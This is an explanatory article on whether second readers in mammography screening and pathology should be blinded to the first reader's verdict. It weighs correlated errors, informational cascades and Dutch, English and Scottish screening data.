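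Real correlations seem to lie in this range. Gommers and colleagues report how often single readers and pairs flagged women with and without cancer in three national datasets, counting a pair as positive if either reader flagged the woman. Putting their averages into the formula gives these rough values:

| | One reader misses | Both readers miss | Correlation, misses | Correlation, false recalls | Second reader blinded? |
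|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 29.8% | 18.4% | 0.46 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Sweden | 37.0% | 29.7% | 0.69 | 0.56 | At most centres |
| England | 21.8% | 17.0% | 0.72 | 0.64 | Not at most centres |

Norway, where every second reader was blinded, has the lowest correlations, and Gommers suggests blinding as one possible reason why Norwegian pairs disagreed more. But Sweden also blinded most of its second readers, and its correlation for missed cancers is nearly the same as England's. The programmes also differ in other ways. Norwegian radiologists score each mammogram from 1 to 5, and any score of 2 or more sends it to a consensus meeting, so they can flag a slight doubt without much consequence. English readers may be more reluctant, because a second vote for recall usually means the woman is recalled.

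In the blinded Dutch series by Coolen and colleagues, the second reader missed about two thirds of the cancers that the first reader had missed. If both readers had the same overall miss rate, this implies a rough correlation of 0.5 between their misses. Some of those cancers were probably invisible or absent when the images were taken, which raises the correlation.

We cannot tell from a high correlation alone what caused it. Strigini and colleagues warn that if a reader tends to fail when the software fails, the software may be influencing the reader, or the sample may mix easy cases with hard ones. The model by Gommers and colleagues has the same limitation. It gives each mammogram a difficulty that affects both readers, and they fitted it to the rates at which real pairs disagreed. If some second readers had been following the first, the extra agreement would have appeared in the model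 as a property of the mammograms. Separating the two causes requires comparing blinded and unblinded second readers on similar cases.

### The case for letting the second reader look

The first reader's verdict is evidence, and a blinded second reader can't use it. Suppose a second reader studies an ambiguous mammogram and puts the chance of cancer at 2%. First readers in the invented programme recall 75% of women with cancer and 4% of healthy women, so a recall is about 19 times as likely if the woman has cancer. The second reader's estimate should rise to about 28% on learning that the first reader wanted a recall, or fall to about 0.5% on learning that the first reader passed the case. The adjustments should be smaller if the two readers find the same cases difficult, but they should rarely be zero.

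Economic theory gives this argument some support. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) analysed people who choose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. He notes that with only two people, letting the second see the first person's choice leads to the best outcome possible under those constraints.

A second reader who weighed the first verdict correctly and had the last word could not do worse by seeing that verdict, since they could always disregard it. When either reader can trigger a recall, the second reader very nearly has the last word, because once the first has passed a woman, the second alone decides whether she is recalled. The case for blinding under that rule therefore has to rest on how real readers behave. They may give the first verdict too much weight, or search the image less thoroughly once they know a colleague has passed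 it.

### Counting the first verdict twice

A second reader who takes the first verdict into account also creates a problem for anyone who uses both verdicts, such as an arbitrator, a panel or the hospital doctor to whom the woman is referred. The second verdict already reflects the first, so treating the two as separate opinions counts the first one twice.

Agreement between the readers consequently means less than it seems to. In the invented programme, the chance of cancer after two matching verdicts depends heavily on the correlation:

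| | Chance of cancer after a recall verdict | Chance of cancer after a "normal" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 13% | 1 in 480 |
| Two agree, r = 0 | 74% | 1 in 1,800 |
| Two agree, r = 0.4 | 23% | 1 in 850 |
| Two agree, r = 0.7 | 16% | 1 in 610 |

If the correlation between two readers' errors is 0.7, a second vote for recall raises the chance of cancer only from 13% to 16%. A doctor who assumed the errors were unrelated would estimate it at 74%.

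A yes-or-no verdict also leaves out the evidence behind it. If a second reader was inclined to clear a case but deferred to a colleague's recall, the record is the same as if they had seen an obvious tumour. Banerjee traces the harm in his model to this loss of information. When people can give finely graded answers instead of picking from a few options, later people can work out what earlier ones knew, and the problem can disappear. A five-point score like Norway's records more of each reader's evidence than a yes or no.

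The loss grows as more people choose in turn. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, considered a line of people choosing between two options. Each has an equally reliable private clue and can see all the earlier choices. The first person follows their own clue. The second makes the same choice if their clue agrees with it. If their clue conflicts, the evidence is evenly balanced and they toss a coin. If the first two choices match, the third person does best to follow them, even if their own clue points the other way. The third choice therefore adds no new evidence, so the fourth person and everyone after them are in the same position, which is called an informational cascade.

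Cascades are often wrong. If each clue is right 70% of the time, the formulas in Bikhchandani and colleagues imply that about 25% of long lines settle on the wrong option, which is hardly better than the 30% error rate of one person deciding alone. A majority vote among nine people who judged separately would be wrong only about 10% of the time.

Bikhchandani and colleagues applied the idea to medical fads such as routine tonsillectomy, and concluded that "withholding the first opinion from the second doctor may be advisable". The first opinion alone can start a cascade if the second doctor has reason to think that the first is better informed, although the researchers' basic model requires two matching choices. A junior radiologist in Scotland who can see that a senior colleague has passed a mammogram may be in that position. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect similar results when information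 takes effort to gather, with people gathering it only until a cascade begins and imitating after that.

Both papers suggest hiding the early choices temporarily. Banerjee shows that a large enough group can do better if the first several people choose without seeing one another's choices and everyone after them can see the earlier choices. In screening, the equivalent is two blinded readings followed by an arbitrator who sees both.

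The second reader could also judge the case alone, then see the first reader's opinion and reconsider. Strigini and colleagues describe this procedure for radiologists using detection software, and think it protects their judgement better than showing them everything at once. They also doubt that readers reliably follow it unless the set-up forces them to. If a programme saved the second reader's verdicts from both before and after they saw the first opinion, they could use the first reader's evidence, and an arbitrator would still know what each reader had thought independently.

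### Pooling judgements that people made separately

Several studies have measured the benefit of combining opinions that doctors formed independently. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used a test in which 101 American radiologists read 182 mammograms, with about 92 readings per mammogram. They used a computer to draw random groups of up to 15 radiologists and applied different voting rules to each group's verdicts.

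One rule was a simple majority. Another, the quorum rule, was to recall a woman if the share of readers voting for recall reached a preset threshold. With two readers, the lowest possible quorum recalls her if either reader votes for recall, and the highest only if both do. Wolf and colleagues chose the thresholds using half of the mammograms and tested them on the other half.

Single radiologists found 76.2% of the cancers and wrongly recalled 33.6% of the healthy women, a far higher rate than in real screening. Groups of five could find 86.1% of the cancers with about the same rate of false recalls. If more members had to agree before a woman was recalled, the groups could instead cut false recalls to 22.6% and find about as many cancers as a single reader. The groups also did better than their own best member. Most of the gain from adding readers came from the first nine.

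Pooling helps in other specialties too. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) found that it improved accuracy on images of the lower back, and *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) found the same for simulated groups of general practitioners. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) combined doctors' ranked lists of possible diagnoses for online cases. Groups as small as two outperformed individual physicians, and groups of non-specialists outperformed individual specialists in the specialists' own fields.

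These studies show that separate opinions are worth combining. They can't show how much of the gain would disappear if the doctors saw one another's answers, because they didn't test the same doctors under that condition.

The mammography results show roughly how much correlation remains when no reader can follow another. If the radiologists' errors had been unrelated, a simple majority of five would have found about 91% of the cancers and wrongly recalled about 21% of the healthy women. Voting in the real groups of five found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than a single reader did, but the gains fell well short of that. Even with a quorum that allowed as many false recalls as a single reader makes, the groups found only 86.1% of the cancers. The radiologists had not seen one another's verdicts, so anchoring on a colleague cannot explain the shortfall. They must have found many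 of the same mammograms difficult.

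## What happened when screening programmes hid the first reading from the second reader?

In both the Dutch and the English screening programmes, second readers disagreed with the first reader more often when they could not see the first reading. In the Netherlands, blinding led to more women being recalled and a larger share of cancers being found. In England, blinding was associated with slightly fewer recalls and no change in the share of cancers found. The programmes handled disagreements differently, which explains the opposite effects on recall but not why the share of cancers found rose only in the Netherlands.

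### A Dutch region that switched every month

From July 2009 to July 2011, a screening region in the southern Netherlands alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded second reading. In the unblinded months, the second radiologist knew what the first had decided. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, count 44,491 blinded and 42,996 unblinded screens. The region recalled every woman whom either radiologist wanted to recall, and researchers then collected two years of hospital records to find the interval cancers.

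| | Blinded | Unblinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| False alarms, as a share of all women | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 23% |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 76% |

If blinding made no difference, a gap in sensitivity this large would turn up about once in 100 such comparisons. The size of the gain is much less certain, with a rough calculation from the published rates giving a range of about 2 to 13 percentage points.

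Taken alone, the rise in detection from 6.5 to 7.4 per 1,000 women could be due to chance (p = 0.14). This is compatible with the sensitivity result, because the detection rate also depends on how many women happen to have cancer in a given month. Sensitivity compares the cancers found with the cancers missed, which removes most of that variation. Detected and interval cancers together came to 8.9 per 1,000 women in the blinded months and 8.6 in the unblinded ones, so the two groups had about the same amount of cancer to find. Screening found a larger share of it in the blinded months.

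Monthly switching was a good design for this region because it spread blinded and unblinded reading across a period when recall was changing quickly, as digital mammography replaced film. *Trends in the pre-operative diagnosis and surgical management* (Duijm, Strobbe and colleagues, 2023) reports that the region recalled 2.3% of women in 2008–2010 and 3.3% in 2011–2013. If the region had introduced blinding on a fixed date, researchers could not have separated its effect from that trend.

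The study was still not a randomised trial, and it covered one region. The radiologists also knew whether they were in a blinded month. First readers may decide differently when they know a colleague will see their verdict, so the comparison reflects any such change as well as the second reader's response.

### Four extra false alarms for each extra cancer

Per 1,000 women screened, blinding produced 4.4 more recalls and 0.9 more detected cancers, or roughly four extra false alarms for each extra cancer. That is close to the programme's usual ratio, since about one in four or five recalled women had cancer with or without blinding. The ratio also fits the simple copying model, but this is weak evidence for the model because the figure of 0.9 is so uncertain.

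Some of the extra false alarms led to a needle biopsy. Weber and colleagues counted two types of core needle biopsy, in which a doctor removes a thin cylinder of tissue through a hollow needle. One type uses ultrasound to guide the needle, and the other, called stereotactic biopsy, uses X-ray images taken from two angles.

| Biopsies per 1,000 screens | Blinded | Unblinded |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound-guided, all women | 7.5 | 6.0 |
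| Ultrasound-guided, women without cancer | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Stereotactic, all women | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| Stereotactic, women without cancer | 5.9 | 4.7 |

In total, blinded reading led to three more biopsies per 1,000 screens, 2.4 of them in women who turned out not to have cancer. The share of biopsies that found cancer did not differ significantly between blinded and unblinded reading. Weber and colleagues attribute the rise in benign biopsies to blinding. It should be counted among the harms of blinding, because a false alarm that leads to a biopsy is a greater burden than one that leads only to an extra X-ray.

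### What the Dutch second radiologists did with the first verdict

The recall rates alone do not show how seeing the first verdict changed the second radiologist's behaviour. The rates of disagreement do. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues, in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, analysed a slightly smaller set of 84,927 screens from the same two years, 43,184 of them blinded and 41,743 unblinded. In that set, the radiologists had disagreed about 830 of the 1,452 women recalled after blinded reading, but only 346 of the 1,188 recalled after unblinded reading. Dividing by the number of screens gives these rates:

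| Per 1,000 screens | Blinded | Unblinded |
|---|---|---|
| Both radiologists wanted a recall | 14.4 | 20.2 |
| Only one wanted a recall | 19.2 | 8.3 |
| Women recalled | 33.6 | 28.5 |
| Recalls proposed by the average radiologist | 24.0 | 24.3 |

The last row adds the joint recalls to half of the discordant ones, which gives the average for one radiologist. It shows that radiologists were just as willing to recall women in blinded months as in unblinded ones. Blinding raised the programme's recall rate because the two radiologists less often picked the same women.

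Disagreement was 57% lower when the second radiologist could see the first verdict. In the copying model, the same drop would occur if second readers copied the first verdict in 57% of cases and judged the rest alone. Real radiologists probably didn't follow such a simple rule, and may have deferred only when they were in doubt. But it is hard to explain a drop of that size by both readers finding the same mammograms difficult, because the mammograms were equally difficult in blinded and unblinded months.

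The table also suggests that seeing the first reading swayed second readers both towards recall and away from it. Unblinded reading had about 11 fewer disagreements per 1,000 screens than blinded reading. A little over half of these seem to have become joint recalls, and the rest joint decisions not to recall. Only the joint decisions not to recall could have caused the programme to miss more cancers. Agreeing with a colleague's recall changed nothing for the woman, because the region would have recalled her on the colleague's reading alone.

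The pattern was clearest for doubtful findings. About a third of recalls in each group were in BI-RADS category 0, which Dutch radiologists use for findings of low suspicion, and only about 7% of those women had cancer. The rates that Klompenhouwer and colleagues give imply that the two readers disagreed on more than four fifths of these recalls when the second could not see the first reading, and on just under half when the second could.

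### English centres that chose for themselves

The English evidence covers far more women but is observational, because each of the 43 centres had chosen for itself whether to blind the second reader. Cooper and colleagues compared 382,490 women whose second reader was blinded with 736,701 whose second reader was not. Every centre sent cases to arbitration when the readers disagreed, and some also did so when both readers wanted a recall, to keep recall rates down.

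Cooper and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how likely the second reader was to recall a woman, given what the first reader had decided. The model allowed for the woman's age, for whether this was her first screen, and for the fact that some readers and some centres recall more women than others. These are the estimates for a first screen:

| First reader's verdict | Second reader recalls, blinded | Second reader recalls, unblinded |
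|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| No recall | 2.33% | 2.32% |

Second readers were about five percentage points more likely to agree with a recall when they could see the first reader's decision. Seeing a decision not to recall seemed to make no difference. The unadjusted figures for all women were similar. Second readers rejected 38.6% of the first reader's recalls when blinded and 33.0% when unblinded.

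The overall effect on disagreement was small. The two readers disagreed about 3.57% of women with blinding and 3.37% without it, a drop of about 6%, compared with the Dutch drop of 57%. This may be partly because some "unblinded" English readers never looked at the first verdict.

Cooper and colleagues then compared the results of screening after arbitration, using interval cancers from the following three years.

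| | Blinded | Unblinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Specificity | 96.89% | 96.68% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.1% | 20.6% |

The small gap in specificity amounts to about two fewer false alarms per 1,000 women. At that rate, the women with unblinded second readers would have had about 1,600 fewer false alarms in total.

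Blinding did not increase sensitivity. The blinded group had a slightly higher detection rate, but it also had slightly more cancer to find, with 10.8 detected and interval cancers per 1,000 women compared with 10.5 in the unblinded group. In Cooper and colleagues' model for detection, the probability that blinding went with a higher rate was 83%, which is suggestive at most. Somewhat more of the cancers in the blinded group were invasive (78.4% against 76.6%), but size, grade and spread to lymph nodes were similar in the two groups.

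### The first readers differed too

One result in the English data is a reason for caution about the rest. First readers recalled 5.09% of women when the second reader was blinded and 5.35% when the second reader was not. The first reader decides before the second reader does, so blinding hides nothing from them. If the two groups had differed only in what the second reader could see, the first readers' recall rates should have matched.

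The gap in recall rates was 0.45 percentage points among second readers (4.73% against 5.18%) and 0.26 points, more than half as large, among first readers. Some of the apparent effect of blinding on recall therefore probably came from differences that existed before the second reading.

Cooper and colleagues offer several explanations. First readers may decide differently when they know that a colleague will see their verdict. Readers who regularly judge cases alone may get better at it, which would also improve their first readings. The centres that chose blinding may also have had more experienced staff, or served women who were easier to screen. Either of the first two explanations would make the gap a benefit of blinding, though not one that comes from preventing anchoring. Under the third, blinding would not have caused the gap.

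The model partly corrects for this problem by comparing readers and centres with their own usual tendencies. After that adjustment, the odds of recall for a 59-year-old who had been screened before were still 13% lower with blinding. Cooper and colleagues repeated the analysis at the six centres that used both settings, where 179,573 women attended, and found 12% lower odds. This is reassuring because women at the same centre come from the same local population and are seen by much the same staff. But readers at those centres chose the setting themselves, so the same gap would appear if the more selective readers preferred to work blinded.

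The result also depends on which of the trial's centres are included. Among 207,595 women at eight centres in the Midlands, blinded second readers were probably more likely than unblinded ones to recall a woman at her first screen and less likely at later ones. In the full trial data, recall was lower with blinding at both first and later screens, although the difference was smaller at first screens.

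Second readers at unblinded centres recalled more women only when the first reader had done so, as one would expect if they were following the first reader's recalls. Confounding explains this pattern less easily. If staff at those centres were just quicker to recall women, their second readers should also have recalled more of the women whom the first reader had not recalled.

The same reasoning makes the result for "no recall" a little less secure. Second readers at unblinded centres might have been following normal verdicts too, while a general readiness to recall cancelled out the effect. But if normal verdicts had influenced them as strongly as recalls did, the effect would have been hard to hide. Seeing a recall reduced the second reader's dissent by about a sixth, and a similar reduction after normal verdicts would have lowered the rate of second-reader recalls from 2.33% to about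 1.95%. To bring the rate back up to 2.32%, second readers would have had to be nearly a fifth more inclined to recall after a normal verdict, whereas first readers at these centres recalled only 5% more women. Normal verdicts may still have had a weak influence.

### Why blinding raised recalls in one country and not the other

The Dutch region recalled every case on which the two readers disagreed, while English centres sent these cases to arbitration. Following the first reader's decision therefore had different effects in the two programmes.

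| First verdict | Second reader's own view | Effect of following the first, Netherlands | Effect of following the first, England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | No recall needed | None, because she is recalled either way | She is usually recalled without arbitration |
| No recall | Recall | She is not recalled, when she would have been | Her case does not go to arbitration |

In the Dutch region, then, a second reader who followed the first could only lower the number of recalls. Blinding restored the lost recalls, including those that found cancer. In England, second readers followed the first reader's decisions to recall, and apparently no others, so seeing the first verdict could only increase recalls. Blinding sent more of the women recalled by the first reader to arbitration, where many were cleared.

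A fairly modest tendency for unblinded second readers to follow the first reader is enough to produce a difference in recall rates of about the size observed. Blinded second readers rejected a first reader's recall more often, by a raw difference of 5.6 percentage points, and first readers at unblinded centres recalled 5.35% of women. Multiplying the two figures gives about 0.3% of women who went straight to recall when a blinded second reader might have sent them to arbitration. From Cooper and colleagues' counts, arbitration ended in a recall for roughly one woman in five, if all joint recalls stood. Following would then have raised the recall rate by about 0.24 points, and the observed difference was 0.20. This does not show that following caused the whole difference, because the first readers' behaviour must also have contributed.

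In the Dutch data, too, the effect of blinding on recall depended on the rule for settling disagreements. Cooper and colleagues note that when a third reader settled them in a later exercise, blinded reading would have led to slightly fewer recalls than unblinded reading (2.2% against 2.3%), whereas under the original rule it had led to more.

Both teams recommended blinding, but for nearly opposite reasons. The Dutch researchers wanted the extra sensitivity and accepted more recalls to get it. Cooper and colleagues recommended blinding for centres with arbitration because it might spare women unnecessary recalls. They warned that their findings do not apply to programmes that recall every discordant case.

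The warning now applies in the other direction too, because the Dutch programme has changed its rule. The gain of seven points came from a system in which one radiologist's suspicion was always enough for a recall. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the two readers disagree, the second reader now looks again with the first verdict in view, the two seek consensus, or a third reader decides.

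### Why did only the Dutch programme become more sensitive?

Arbitration can account for some of the difference in sensitivity, since a third reader may dismiss a cancer that only one reader spotted. In the later Dutch exercise, arbitration reduced the advantage of blinding from about seven points to about three. In a study of that size, the remaining gap could be real or due to chance, and there was no gap in England.

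Chance alone does not easily explain the difference between the English and Dutch results. The English difference ranges roughly from 1.6 points worse with blinding to 1.3 points better, while the Dutch range starts at about 2 points better. A true gain of one or two points in both countries would only just be compatible with the data. Confounding may also have hidden a benefit in England, because the centres that chose blinding might have had lower sensitivity without it. No direct evidence supports this, and the first readers' lower recall rate could reflect either better or more conservative reading.

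The two programmes' different recall rates might also matter. Van der Waal and colleagues asked 21 Dutch radiologists to mark their level of suspicion on a continuous scale while reading ordinary screening examinations, which let the researchers estimate cancer detection at other recall thresholds. Detection rises steeply until a radiologist recalls about 2% of women, then flattens between 2% and 3%. English readers recall about 5% of women, twice as many as the Dutch readers, so one might expect them to leave fewer cancers for a second reader to find.

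But 8.9% of the detected cancers in the English series described earlier were found only by the second reader, compared with 11.7% in Coolen and colleagues' blinded Dutch series. The English programme could therefore have missed many cancers if its second readers had started to follow the first readers' normal verdicts.

The same curve helps show whether the Dutch gain came just from recalling more women. van der Waal and colleagues estimate that a radiologist who lowered the threshold enough to recall another 0.5% of women would find only 0.14 more cancers per 1,000. Blinding increased recalls by a similar amount but found 0.9 more per 1,000. Either a separate second reading finds far more cancers for each extra recall than a single reader with a lower threshold does, or the higher detection in the Dutch months with blinding was due to chance. Coolen and colleagues' results favour the first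 explanation, since their blinded second readers found 0.8 more cancers per 1,000 while recalling an extra 0.6% of women. The comparison is loose, because the curve comes from 2019 and describes single readers.

The most likely explanation is that unblinded readers behaved differently in the two countries. Dutch second readers seem to have followed the first reader's normal verdicts as well as recalls, whereas English second readers seem to have followed only recalls. If so, seeing the first reading had not made the English readers miss cancers, and blinding them could not improve detection.

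But nobody knows why the readers behaved differently. Perhaps Dutch radiologists always read the first verdict, while English readers looked at it mainly when they had already noticed something themselves. About 95% of first verdicts in England are normal, so there is little reason to check each one. Neither team recorded when second readers looked at the first verdict or what they did next, and Cooper and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study.

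Later results from the Dutch region are consistent with good sensitivity under blinding, but they cannot confirm that blinding raised it. Coolen and colleagues' blinded series had a programme sensitivity of 81% but no unblinded group for comparison. The region had made blinding permanent by 2015, and its recall rate then fell to 2.2% in 2017–2019, with 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women. A programme with blinded reading can evidently still have a low recall rate, since other changes can outweigh the effect of blinding.

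### Deference to senior colleagues

Neither the Dutch nor the English comparison shows which readers follow which colleagues. De Vries and colleagues examined this in 83,265 cases from 2015 to 2020 at one screening centre in north-east Scotland. Eleven readers, with one to 20 years of experience, had worked in 81 combinations of first and second reader. The records did not show which second readers had looked at the first verdict, so the study could only test whether agreement varied with seniority.

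De Vries and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.96 across pairs of readers. Pairs agreed more when the first reader was the more experienced than when the second reader was. The correlation between agreement and the second reader's advantage in experience was −0.395, so the difference in experience accounted for about 16% of the variation in agreement between pairs.

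This is evidence of deference because some readers' agreement varied with who read first. Kappa is the same whichever reader is labelled the first, so if two people judged independently, a junior and a senior reader should agree about as often when the senior reads first as when the junior does. De Vries and colleagues tested this by comparing each reader's agreement with the same partners when reading first and when reading second. Agreement differed significantly with the order for four of the ten readers they could test. By chance alone, about one reader in 20 would be expected to show such a difference.

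When a junior second reader gives weight to a senior colleague's verdict, the junior's own verdict adds little and fewer cases reach arbitration, though the junior may well be right to give it weight. De Vries and colleagues estimated that a pair of readers with a kappa of 0.8 would send 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the third reader than a pair with a kappa of 0.4.

Knowing whether a person or an AI made the first reading can also make a second reader more critical. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), second readers corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when told which it was, and 13.6% when not told.

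De Vries and colleagues found that pairs of readers in Scotland who agreed more often did not differ significantly in recall rates, cancer detection rates, or how often the third reader recalled the women they disagreed about. This is only weak evidence that high agreement is harmless. The study included 712 cancers, or about nine per pair, which is too few to identify a pair that missed a tenth more cancers than average. Some pairs had read only a hundred or so cases together, so detection rates ranged from zero to 31 per 1,000.

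Interval cancers would have been a better test, because a cancer that a junior reader marks as normal in deference to a senior one is likely to be diagnosed later as an interval cancer. De Vries and colleagues left them out because each pair of readers would have had too few to analyse, and they say the study does not rule out a link between agreement and outcomes.

They suggest that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers, since seeing an experienced colleague's verdict would help them learn. During that time, though, the women whose mammograms they read would get something closer to a single reading by the senior colleague. The newcomer could learn just as much by recording a verdict before seeing the colleague's.

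## How far does seeing the first diagnosis sway a second pathologist?

In a randomised trial, skin pathologists who saw a colleague's conflicting diagnosis were 38% to 52% more likely to shift towards it, even when their own first diagnosis had been right. But in a separate study, where the earlier diagnoses often matched what the next pathologist would have said anyway, groups of three were about equally accurate whether or not they saw those diagnoses. The clearer drawback of seeing them was that the groups agreed on a wrong answer more often.

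### A trial with conflicting diagnoses

For *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022) recruited 149 American dermatopathologists, who specialise in diagnosing skin tissue. Each diagnosed one of five sets of 18 biopsies of moles and melanomas, 90 cases in all, without any information about earlier diagnoses.

At least a year later, each participant received the same 18 cases again. The researchers did not tell participants they had seen the slides before, according to the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*. For a random selection of the cases, the researchers showed the participant another dermatopathologist's diagnosis. These diagnoses were real, but the researchers chose ones that were either more or less severe than the participant's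 original diagnosis. For the remaining cases, they told participants that no earlier diagnosis was available.

Participants placed each case in one of five classes:

- Class I: ordinary or slightly abnormal moles
- Class II: moderately abnormal moles
- Class III: severely abnormal moles, and melanoma still confined to the top layer of skin
- Class IV: thin invasive melanoma
- Class V: thicker invasive melanoma

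The cases with no earlier diagnosis served as the control. Pathologists often change their minds when they read a difficult slide twice, so some participants would have moved to a more severe class anyway. The trial measured how much more often they did so after seeing a more severe diagnosis, and how much more often they moved to a less severe class after seeing a less severe one. Participants gave 5,322 diagnoses over the two rounds.

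The first column below gives the trial's main results. The other two, from The Hospitalist (2022), split the cases by whether the participant's own first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis. The figures are relative risks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | All cases | Own first diagnosis right | Own first diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved up after seeing a more severe diagnosis | 1.52 (1.34–1.73) | 1.96 (1.31–2.93) | 1.46 (1.27–1.68) |
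| Moved down after seeing a less severe diagnosis | 1.38 (1.19–1.59) | 1.37 (1.14–1.64) | 1.32 (1.07–1.64) |

A relative risk of 1.52 means that if 20 in 100 participants would have raised the severity of their diagnosis anyway, about 30 in 100 would do so after seeing a more severe one. It does not mean that half of the participants changed their diagnosis.

The pull towards more severe diagnoses was stronger, but the gap between 1.52 and 1.38 is small enough to be due to chance. Elmore told The Hospitalist that the stronger pull was "understandable", because pathologists worry about missing something, and she may be right if the difference is real.

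The middle column is the most worrying, since any move away from a correct class makes the diagnosis wrong. A participant who had been right the first time was almost twice as likely to over-diagnose the case after seeing a more severe diagnosis. Participants who had been right weren't necessarily easier to sway. If they seldom moved to a more severe diagnosis on their own, a few extra changes would produce a large relative risk. The difference between 1.96 and 1.46 could also be due to chance.

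### Pathologists who said they were not influenced

Before the trial, 31% of participants said earlier diagnoses did not influence their second opinions at all, and the other 69% said they were "somewhat influenced", according to Healio's *Second opinions often influenced by first diagnosis* (2022). None reported a great influence.

Pathologists who had said they were not influenced by the first diagnosis were swayed towards a less severe diagnosis about as much as the others. They may have been a little harder to sway towards a more severe one (a relative risk of 1.29, against 1.64 for the others), but the difference was not statistically significant. A laboratory therefore can't count on its consultants to disregard a diagnosis it has shown them, even if they say it doesn't influence them.

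Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues thought the trial might understate the effect in practice. They reasoned, according to AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022), that some participants might have kept notes from the first round, that people may be harder to influence in a test, and that all the participants had specialist training. But the senior author, Kathleen Kerr, suggested in the University of Washington's account that the effect was large because these biopsies are so hard to diagnose. In clearer cases, conflicting diagnoses would be rarer, and pathologists would probably find them easier to reject.

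### Why the trial cannot measure accuracy

The diagnosis participants saw always conflicted with their own earlier one, so following it would introduce an error whenever they had been right the first time. If they had been wrong, following it might have corrected the mistake. The right-hand column of the table shows that participants also changed their diagnoses in these cases, but not how many ended up in the correct class.

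Elmore told The Medical Republic, in *Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?*, that knowing the first diagnosis "lowers the accuracy", but the trial does not establish this. It shows that seeing a wrong diagnosis can lead a pathologist to abandon a right one, but provides little evidence of how often seeing a right diagnosis corrects a pathologist's mistake.

Between equally good pathologists, the two effects can cancel out. Suppose that two pathologists judge 100 cases separately and each gets 65 right. In 30 cases, only one of them is right. The second pathologist then sees the first one's diagnoses and gives way in 10 of those 30, correcting five wrong diagnoses and abandoning five right ones. The second pathologist still gets 65 right.

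| | Judging separately | Second pathologist sometimes gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 55 |
| Only the first right | 15 | 10 |
| Only the second right | 15 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 25 |
| Total right, second pathologist | 65 | 65 |

The second pathologist abandons five correct diagnoses and five wrong ones, so their accuracy stays the same. But both pathologists are now wrong in 25 cases instead of 20. The pair therefore catches fewer errors, and a study that measured only each pathologist's own accuracy would not show this.

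### Groups of three, with and without the earlier diagnoses

Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, measured accuracy on 100 biopsies, 20 from each of the five classes, by comparing every diagnosis with the one three experts had agreed on for that biopsy.

Seventy-four dermatopathologists read the slides without seeing anyone else's diagnosis. Kerr and colleagues used these readings to calculate the accuracy of one pathologist and of three blinded ones. Another 151 dermatopathologists gave unblinded opinions. They each read ten cases with one earlier diagnosis shown for each case, then, a year or more later, ten different cases with two earlier diagnoses shown for each. Kerr and colleagues decided each final diagnosis by the majority rule used in the simulations of second opinions described earlier.

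| | Correct final diagnoses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One pathologist | 65.3% | 63.4–67.2% |
| Three blinded pathologists | 69.2% | 66.3–72.1% |
| Three pathologists, the later ones seeing earlier diagnoses | 69.9% | 68.0–71.7% |

Adding two more opinions helped modestly, and hiding the earlier diagnoses made no clear difference. The result was similar for the 45 cases on which at least 30% of the first pathologists had wanted a second opinion. It was also similar when Kerr and colleagues merged the five classes into three by risk and treatment.

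The study could still have missed a real loss from unblinded reading. If the two estimates for groups of three are treated as independent, a rough range for the difference runs from unblinded groups being about three points worse than blinded ones to four points better. Three blinded pathologists were only about four points better than one, so the data cannot rule out that seeing earlier diagnoses removes most of the benefit of adding readers.

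Kerr and colleagues compared blinded and unblinded pathologists from two separate studies, rather than assigning pathologists to the groups at random. The unblinded group had slightly more years of experience, which could have hidden a small loss of accuracy from seeing the first diagnosis.

### When unanimity means less

The larger difference was in how often the three pathologists agreed. All three chose the same class for 49.9% of blinded readings and 59.8% of unblinded ones. When the final diagnosis was wrong, they were unanimous in 19.0% of blinded readings and 29.9% of unblinded ones.

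Combining these percentages with the accuracy figures gives an approximate breakdown of 100 cases:

| | Blinded | Unblinded |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 44 | 51 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 6 | 9 |
| Split, final diagnosis right | 25 | 19 |
| Split, final diagnosis wrong | 25 | 21 |

A unanimous diagnosis was therefore wrong about 12% of the time with blinding and 15% without it. Kerr and colleagues do not report these figures, which are calculated from rounded averages, so the three-point gap is uncertain.

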